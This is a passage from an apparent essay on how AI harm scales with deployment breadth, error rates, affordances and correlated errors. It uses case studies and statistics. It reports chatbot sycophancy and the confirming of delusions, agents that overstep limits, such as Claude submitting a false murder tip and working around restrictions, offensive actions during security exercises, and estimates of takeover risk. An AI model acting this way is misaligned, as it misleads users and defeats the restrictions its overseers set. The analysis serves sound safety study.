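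The harm in these examples was mostly wasted time, but the essay argues that the same tendency would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. In the most direct route to catastrophe it describes, more capable models pursue the appearance of success more broadly and over longer periods, even tampering with how people judge their work long after it is done. These models would plan a good deal, as Hubinger expected of any system that poses a serious risk.

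## Deployment breadth: how rare or small errors add up

A misgeneralized heuristic can do more harm without becoming any more capable, simply because more people use the system that contains it. Deployment breadth is the number of people, decisions or places a system reaches. If people use a system $N$ times, a fraction $p$ of those uses go wrong, and each error does harm $h$ on average, then

$$\text{expected harm}=N\,p\,h$$

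Optimization strength affects this total only through $p$ and $h$. A planner that finds an extreme action may do great harm in a single use, but a clumsy rule can do as much harm in total if it is used often enough. If an assistant wastes ten minutes of someone's time in one use out of a thousand, a billion uses a day would waste about 19 years of human time daily.

Whether a million small annoyances are as bad as one person losing 19 years is a moral question that arithmetic can't settle. The total is a better guide when each error is serious in itself. And for some errors, such as giving someone working instructions for a weapon, even one may be too many. What matters then is the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses. If failures are independent, it is

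$$1-(1-p)^N$$

(When copies of a system fail together, the average number of failures stays the same, but they come in clusters.) With an error rate of one in a million, the two formulas give:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A test of 10,000 queries would miss a one-in-a-million error 99 times out of 100, yet at a billion uses a day the error would occur about 1,000 times daily. Even zero failures in 10,000 queries would rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3 in 10,000, and a rate just below that would mean nearly 300,000 failures a day.

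### Forecasting failures too rare for a test to show

Developers cannot practically test a model on a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes learning from queries that could have produced a harmful answer but didn't. An ordinary test takes one answer per query and records whether it was harmful. The paper's method instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is one in 10,000.

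Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. As more queries come in, the worst one so far gets worse, and Jones and colleagues found that it does so at a predictable pace. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect that the top scores will follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution. In that case

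$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The forecaster fits the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Every tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of $10^{-9}$ and the worst $10^{-6}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about $10^{-4}$, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 500, and the worst of a million about 1 in 60. The testers would probably never have seen a harmful answer, but they could predict that some user will find a query that produces one fairly often.

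Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the top ones. Low forecasts give developers false confidence. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

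They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ queries gets a harmful answer, which is given by the second formula above with a separate probability for each query. This chance can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a more efficient way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They altered the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it misbehaved more often, and collected answers from the copy. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the copy. If the copy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original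 would, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training, to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but when it answered each one 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Innocent-looking changes of wording also had large effects. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%. Using estimates for many wordings, Angell and colleagues could predict the worst-case risk on held-out queries, though many of these were probably rewordings of requests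 already in the test set.

Both methods assume that test queries and queries after release come from the same distribution, but a misgeneralized heuristic fails mainly on inputs unlike those its developers used. The methods can therefore find rare failures, but not failures that require conditions missing from the test. For example, if the coin had been in its usual place in every test level, extrapolation would not have revealed that the CoinRun agent ignores coins. Someone also has to decide beforehand which behavior to look for.

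### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with a common error that its testers had missed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users complained that it praised virtually any idea, including delusional and destructive ones.

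OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It had said in a first statement a few days earlier, quoted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

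By the earlier questions for sorting failures, this looks mostly like misspecification. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the training signal rewarded agreement even on familiar inputs. But the model probably learned a shallow rule, something like "side with the user", and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it planned to gain users' approval.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

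The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI did not say how many people used the faulty version. ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users during 2025, so the number was probably in the hundreds of millions, although many were probably asking about things like recipes or spreadsheets, where flattery does little damage. OpenAI also published no error rate or estimate of harm, so $N$ is the only one of the formula's three quantities that is roughly known.

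A few hundred conversations would probably have revealed the problem to anyone measuring sycophancy, so tail forecasting would not have helped much here. A larger A/B test would have made matters worse, since it would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update.

### How often harmful patterns occur in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, other Claude models graded the conversations, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe problem was that Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or presented invented information as fact, which happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in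 1,300.

At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Sharma and colleagues consider that volume conservative for a chatbot, given the size of ChatGPT's audience. But the rate comes from Claude conversations, and they expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

These figures are for conversations that could have distorted someone's beliefs. Users showed signs of adopting or acting on a false belief in a smaller group, 0.048% of the total. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because people who later regret following Claude's advice may not return to the conversation to say so.

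Grading errors could instead inflate the rate. At 0.076%, the sample contains about 1,140 severe conversations. If the grader wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Sharma and colleagues checked their grader against human labels and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level. That still leaves plenty of room for error at such low rates, so the order of magnitude is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

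Rates also vary widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe problems in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the traffic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, for instance by saying a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

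The sycophancy rate, $p$, was highest for spirituality, at 38%, compared with 25% for relationships. But far more people asked about relationships. Most of the sycophantic conversations ($N \times p$) were therefore about relationships, so Anthropic concentrated its retraining there. In a stress test on relationship guidance, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor.

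Error rates also depend on who is using the system and for how long. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. These percentages measure users' distress, not the model's mistakes. But with 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week for whom a bad answer could be extremely serious. Even a low average error rate could do serious harm if the errors fall mainly on them.

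*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on real conversations from 18 people who said they had fallen into "delusional spirals", in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's unfounded beliefs. Several harmful behaviors became more frequent as the conversation grew longer. The chance of harm per message, $p$, is therefore not constant, and a hundred messages from one person in a crisis are more dangerous than one message each from a hundred people.

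Studies of individual cases show what the harm looks like, but not how common it is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 first-hand and second-hand reports. The people described had often lost insight into their condition, and some had stopped sleeping properly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of their conversations, but this doesn't prove that it was unusually harmful, because it was the default model in the most popular chatbot for much of that time.

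Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment that helps show whether optimization strength or breadth matters more. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgment. With that reward model, total harm would depend mainly on the base rate and the number of conversations. Optimizing for raw user ratings might be worse, because users gave the problematic conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

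### A weak push on many people and a strong push on a few

If the harm per use is tiny, as with a slight bias in how a chatbot discusses politics, even a huge number of uses may not add up to much. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment that helps quantify this. They told their chatbots to persuade people, so the results concern the size of an effect, not how often a heuristic misgeneralizes.

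They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they divided the participants into three groups. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. After eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

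The covert campaign moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large.

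The covert push was weak partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to make it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. In the harm formula, $N$ should therefore count only the uses in which a faulty rule comes into play, which may be a small fraction of all uses. But even among people who encountered the covert arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. People with more natural openings for the topic heard more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

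If the point estimates are right, a covert push on 100 million voters would change a million opinions, and open conversations could do the same with fewer than 5 million people. The covert push is weaker per person, so it has the larger total effect only if it reaches at least 21 times as many people. That is realistic for a popular chatbot, since few users would agree to sit through a political argument. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

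However, small pushes add up only if they point the same way. The chatbot in this experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, and much of the effect on a vote would have canceled out. A sycophantic chatbot instead reinforces what people already think, which might leave the average opinion unchanged while making individuals more extreme or more deluded. To swing an election by accident, a heuristic would need to consistently favor one side of a question that many voters care about.

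There is little sign so far that chatbots have had such an effect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that AI's strong results in persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world.

### Whether breadth is really to blame

Breadth multiplies benefits as well as errors. If each use brings an average benefit $b$, the net effect is

$$N(b-p\,h)$$

Suppose each use of a system is worth ten cents, and one use in a million does $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is one cent per use. At a billion uses a day, the system brings $100 million in benefits and $10 million in damage. By this calculation, any system that does more good than harm per use, on average, also does more good than harm at any scale.

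That is correct, so a large number of harmful conversations is not by itself a case against chatbots. But the people who gain the ten cents are mostly not the people who lose $10,000. The calculation also assumes that gains can compensate for any loss, which few people would accept for a catastrophe. And the choice is often between releasing a system now and releasing it after fixing the error, and the benefits are available either way.

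Repairs also scale with deployment. OpenAI estimated that one update to GPT-5 reduced inadequate responses across several mental health topics by 65% to 80% for everyone who used the new version. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans. The models shifted beliefs substantially in both directions. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the conspiracies. At least for this kind of harm, a sentence in a chatbot's instructions can change $p$ for millions of people at once.

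Another objection is that Claude's errors should be compared with the errors people would otherwise have made. If friends flatter each other as often as Claude flatters its users, replacing a friend's advice with Claude's does no additional harm. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whom users would have asked instead. About 22% mentioned other sources of support, and some said they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional, so their alternative may have been no advice.

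Without a measured human error rate to subtract, the chatbot figures are upper limits on the extra harm where people would have received bad advice anyway, but not where AI creates new occasions for it, such as a chatbot answering the two-hundredth message about the same fear at three in the morning. AI can also be more influential than the person it replaces. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers and beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. Its advantage came mainly from producing more information faster, and coached experts could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. A mistaken belief may therefore do more damage when a chatbot argues for it than when a friend does.

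Errors should be found sooner in more widely used systems, but after about the same number of failures. Suppose each failure has a chance $r$ of leading to a report that the company recognizes as a real problem. On average, it will take $1/r$ failures to produce such a report, whatever the error rate and however many people use the system. If $r$ is one in a thousand and the error rate is one in a million, that means about 1,000 failures, which would take about a day in a system with a billion uses a day and almost three years in one with a million.

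So with broader deployment, the company discovers the problem sooner, but not after fewer failures. More failures also occur while the company works on a fix. If the fix takes five days, the larger system fails another 5,000 times and the smaller one about five times.

This process was fast for the GPT-4o update, because the flattery was so blatant that users complained within days. Errors that people welcome are much harder to discover, because $r$ may be close to zero. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users had come to believe something false received more approval than average, and most of those users still held the belief when the conversation ended. A company that relies on ratings to find such errors will mistake them for successes, however many people they affect.

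## Affordances: what a system may do without a check

Total harm depends on the number of uses, the error rate, and $h$, the average harm per error. People largely determine $h$ when they decide what a system may do. An affordance is an action a system is able and permitted to take. A chatbot in a browser window can only display text, but the same model connected to a company's bank account can pay invoices.

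Suppose the model misreads an invoice for €1,250.00 as one for €125,000. If it can only propose the payment, a clerk notices the error and corrects it in ten seconds. If it can pay by itself, it sends €123,750 too much to a supplier who may not return it. The model makes the same mistake and optimizes equally hard in both cases.

A wrong suggestion does little harm only if the person who receives it can tell that it's wrong. In the text-only chatbot conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users ended relationships because of what they read.

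### What makes a power dangerous

The cost of an error depends on how large the effect is, whether anyone can undo it, how long it takes before someone notices, and whether a person reviews the action first. For damage that builds up over time, a rough formula is

$$h=(1-c)(1-u)\,s\,d$$

where $c$ is the share of errors that a reviewer catches beforehand, $u$ is the share of the damage that people can later undo, $s$ is the damage per day, and $d$ is the number of days until someone notices.

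A hypothetical billing agent occasionally overcharges a customer by €10 a day. A reviewer catches 90% of these errors, the company notices the rest after 30 days, and refunds cover 80% of the loss. Each error then costs customers €6 on average. Without the reviewer, it costs €60. If the company also takes a year to notice, it costs €730, about 120 times the original €6, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

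In practice the four properties affect one another. Late discovery usually makes damage harder to undo, because the money is gone or the patient has become sicker. Also, $c$ depends on the kind of error. A clerk who would catch a hundredfold overpayment may well miss an overcharge of 3%.

Reviewing every action is rarely worthwhile. If a check costs a dollar and one action in 10,000 does $1,000 of damage, even a perfect check saves only ten cents per action. If the damage is $100,000, the same check saves ten dollars. It therefore makes sense to let a system act freely where errors do little damage and to require approval where they do a lot, however reliable the system is on average.

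### A risk score that predicted the wrong thing

Hadshar's review describes health care software that had power over who received help and rated Black patients as less sick than they were. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

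The software used insurance claims, without information on race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

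This is misspecification by the three-question test, and Hadshar classifies it the same way. Greater skill wouldn't have helped, because even a perfect prediction of costs would have been biased.

To see how much the choice of signal mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model rated highest risk.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
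|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Stronger optimization can't explain this, since the training procedure was the same.

The hospital used the score in two ways. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. The software sent information about those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

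The doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. The doctors closed about a tenth of that gap, and even this was not distinguishable from chance in the paper's test. A doctor who considers one patient at a time probably can't see that the software scores a whole group too low.

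For a single patient, the error was partly reversible, because someone passed over one year might get in the next. It did more damage because it affected many people and took years to discover. The data began in 2013, and the study appeared in 2019. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. But it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs, and a check that relies on the same proxy as the system can't reveal that the proxy is wrong.

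After hearing of the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, this change was still experimental, and they hoped to include it in a later version of the product.

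### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that repeatedly scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) independently tested the model by comparing its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center in 2018 and 2019.

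A standard measure for such a model is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

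This case is harder to classify than the risk score. The drop in accuracy looks like capability misgeneralization, since a model that had worked in Epic's own tests did much worse at a new hospital. But the two teams defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the drop. The news site STAT reported that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so it could score a patient as high risk because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model's accuracy fell to near chance on predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned, at least in part, to recognize patients whom doctors were already worried about, a shallow proxy that is useless for early warning.

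The alert had little power compared with the risk score. It only advised, so a false alarm took a few minutes of a doctor's time, although several thousand of them can lead staff to ignore later alerts. Nobody reviews the alerts that a model fails to give. If nurses and doctors come to rely on the system, the absence of an alert has the same effect as an unreviewed decision that a patient is fine. The same was true of patients below the 55th percentile in the care program, whom the software never referred to a doctor. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether missed alerts harmed anyone, and patients without an alert still had doctors looking after them.

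STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised its sepsis model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training addresses differences between a new hospital and those where the model was first trained, but it would not remove a proxy that predicts sepsis for the wrong reason in the local data too.

### Agents that finish the form

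Both hospital systems produced a number, and a person or a fixed procedure acted on it. In a software agent, a language model acts directly, opening web pages, clicking and typing until it marks its task complete.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled out the tip form as if it might have information about one of the cases, and submitted it. The police later found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

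The Philadelphia police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). By then 81 days had passed. A believable tip might have sent detectives after a false lead or raised a family's hopes. The tip was easy to delete once people knew about it, but nobody knew for over two months. The safeguard that worked was on the police site, outside Anthropic's control, and it might not have stopped a more convincing tip.

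Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitted forms as one of four categories of unintended behavior. The other three involve getting around technical limits or exploiting a software flaw. Anthropic rates the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, and the behavior as much less severe than the intrusions into outside systems it disclosed in July and September. It describes most cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and, in the words Fortune quotes, "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

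In these cases, the agent was able to do things it was not permitted to do. In another incident, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. An instruction to stop changes what is permitted but does not disable the submit button. The relevant affordances for estimating harm are therefore the actions an agent can carry out, including those it has been told to avoid.

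Anthropic is changing its training to make such behavior less likely, which should lower the error rate $p$. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Removing access works immediately and doesn't require knowing why Claude misbehaved.

Whether a habit like finishing the form counts as a shallow heuristic depends on which part of the agent's behavior is considered. Claude had to work out what the page was for and what to write in each field, and it may have compared alternatives, so the agent as a whole is not a heuristic in the strict sense. But the last step, submitting the completed form, may have followed a shallow heuristic. Barnett's larger switch-case agent had the same structure.

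One way to test whether an agent weighs consequences is to change the stakes but keep the task the same, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. An agent that weighs consequences should submit a false tip to a real police department less often than to a dummy page, while one that submits whenever a form is complete should do both equally often.

Anthropic also edited the transcript of one of its more serious incidents, in which models had attacked real systems during security exercises, to make clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Either a habit of continuing the exercise or planning that gives far more weight to completing it than to avoiding harm would explain this. In some of the incidents, the models tried to stop, which is evidence against a completely rigid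 rule.

The training history would matter for the three-question test. Suppose Claude learned to complete forms on practice sites, where submitting a form hurts nobody. Following the rule "submit the form" would then have earned the same reward as following "submit the form unless it would mislead a real person", and the false tip would be goal misgeneralization. If graders instead rewarded finished tasks even when Claude ignored a restriction, the false tip would be misspecification.

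For deciding what powers to grant, the agent's planning matters more than this classification. Even if a persistent agent's habit is as shallow as the red-seeking lander's, a restriction has to withstand the agent's search for ways around it. Hubinger's emphasis on optimization is right here, even though the agent isn't pursuing any grand objective. In the security incidents, Anthropic found that the models did not stray from the exercises they were given, coordinate with other agents or try to conceal evidence.

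### Why capability and deployment are hard to separate

More capable systems usually receive more power. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives this as one of three reasons why risk grows with capability. The others are that more capable systems are more likely to deceive their developers undetected, and that they are better at gaining power or causing problems. According to the essay, organizations have mostly kept AI out of high-stakes settings because it wasn't capable enough to be worth using there. Where mistakes could do serious harm, people have limited its affordances and checked its work. These precautions sacrifice more productivity as systems improve, so the essay predicts that companies will run powerful AI autonomously and at massive scale.

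If so, capability increases harm both directly and through the powers people grant. Let $C$ stand for capability, $A$ for affordances and $H$ for harm, and suppose for simplicity that the relationships are linear:

$$H=\alpha C+\beta A,\qquad A=\gamma C$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $H=(\alpha+\beta\gamma)C$, so we could estimate only the sum $\alpha+\beta\gamma$ from records of past incidents. Attributing the whole trend to strong optimization ($\alpha$) would fit the data as well as attributing it to careless deployment ($\beta\gamma$).

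The records can even make a safer model look more dangerous. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors as the old one, and the company therefore drops a review that used to catch 95% of them. The share of errors that get through rises from 5% to 100%, so harm per use doubles.

Anthropic's incidents show the same difficulty, since the difference in harm reflects the models' assignments as well as their abilities. Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model than Haiku 4.5, was involved in much more serious events, but it was taking part in an exercise that called for a cyberattack, while Haiku 4.5 was trying out tasks on web pages.

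Forecasts also combine capability with affordances. The Redwood Research essay gives a guess of the risk if the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI able to triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess rises to about 5% for a tenfold speedup and 25% for AI only just able to fully automate the research. The essay describes these numbers as very uncertain. They assume that the systems have the affordances it treats as most likely, so the hundredfold increase can't be attributed to capability alone.

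Controlled tests can do better by giving several models the same task and permissions, or by changing nothing but one model's permissions. However, identical permissions don't guarantee identical affordances, because a more capable agent may find an action that its designers thought they had ruled out. It is then unclear whether to count the resulting harm under capability or affordances.

The two hospital systems show that a system can be given a lot of power without being very capable. Neither could plan, and both were far less capable than a modern chatbot. Hospitals used them because they were convenient and seemed accurate enough, and the risk score influenced the care of a great many people for years. These cases don't show how much more harm a capable planner would have done in the same position.

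## Correlated errors: when many copies are wrong together

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the same sepsis model, so a flaw in that model affected all of them. This is a monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same model or on models that err alike. Monocultures can lead to correlated failure, where many copies or models err on the same cases or at the same time.

### The same average, but much worse bad days

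Correlation does not change the expected number of errors. If people use a system $N$ times and each use goes wrong with probability $p$, the average is $Np$ either way. Correlation changes how far the number strays from that average. Count each use as 1 if it goes wrong and 0 if it doesn't. Each use then has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and each pair of uses adds $2r\,p(1-p)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two. With $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, the total is

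$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{errors})=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

With a million uses a day and an error rate of one in 1,000, there are 1,000 errors on an average day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, and nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100 errors. If the pairwise correlation $r$ between errors is just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 3,160.

Since the number of errors can't fall below zero, such a large standard deviation means that most days are better than average and a few are far worse. For example, ten days without errors followed by one day with 11,000 would fit these figures almost exactly.

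A correlation of 0.01, which most studies would dismiss as too small, matters here because a million uses form about 500 billion pairs. Even a correlation of one in a million would double the variance in the number of errors. If errors are independent, going from a million uses to a billion shrinks the standard deviation from 3% of the average to 0.1%, but with a correlation of 0.01 it stays at a little over 300%, however many people use the system.

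### Insurance, backups and second opinions

Insurance relies on pooling risks that rarely cause losses at the same time. If an insurer pays $10,000 for each error in the example above, its expected cost is $10 million a day whether the errors are independent or follow the eleven-day pattern. With independent errors, $11 million in reserve would be enough for nearly any day. In the eleven-day pattern, the insurer needs $110 million for the bad day, and that amount grows in proportion to the number of users it insures on the same system. It can still spread the loss over several years, or over unrelated risks such as house fires, but only if it remains solvent after the first bad day.

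Backups suffer even more. If two systems each fail with probability $p$, the chance that both fail on the same case is

$$p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000, this gives:

| Correlation between the two systems | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the backup only halves the risk, although an engineer who assumed independence would expect it to cut the risk a thousandfold.

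In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether engineers can get good backup models from a single set of training data. They distinguish two reasons why several models trained on the same data might all fail on the same case. One is the random choices made during training. Retraining with new random choices can then help, and under certain conditions the chance that all the models fail shrinks exponentially with their number. The other reason is that the data contain no information about the case.

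Their example is a rare group of qualified applicants. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it entirely about 37% of the time. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's members, and training more models on the same sample won't help. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the chance of a miss to about 0.7%. Many misgeneralized heuristics probably have this second kind of cause. If the coin is at the far right of every CoinRun training level, nothing in the data shows that the coin matters, so another agent trained on the same levels would be a poor backup for the first.

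Second opinions can fail without anyone noticing, because two models that make the same mistake seem to confirm each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it stayed about the same when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

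If $k$ forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation $r$, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this is about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3, which is what the formula yields for an unlimited number of models. Either way, someone who consults all three gains little over consulting one.

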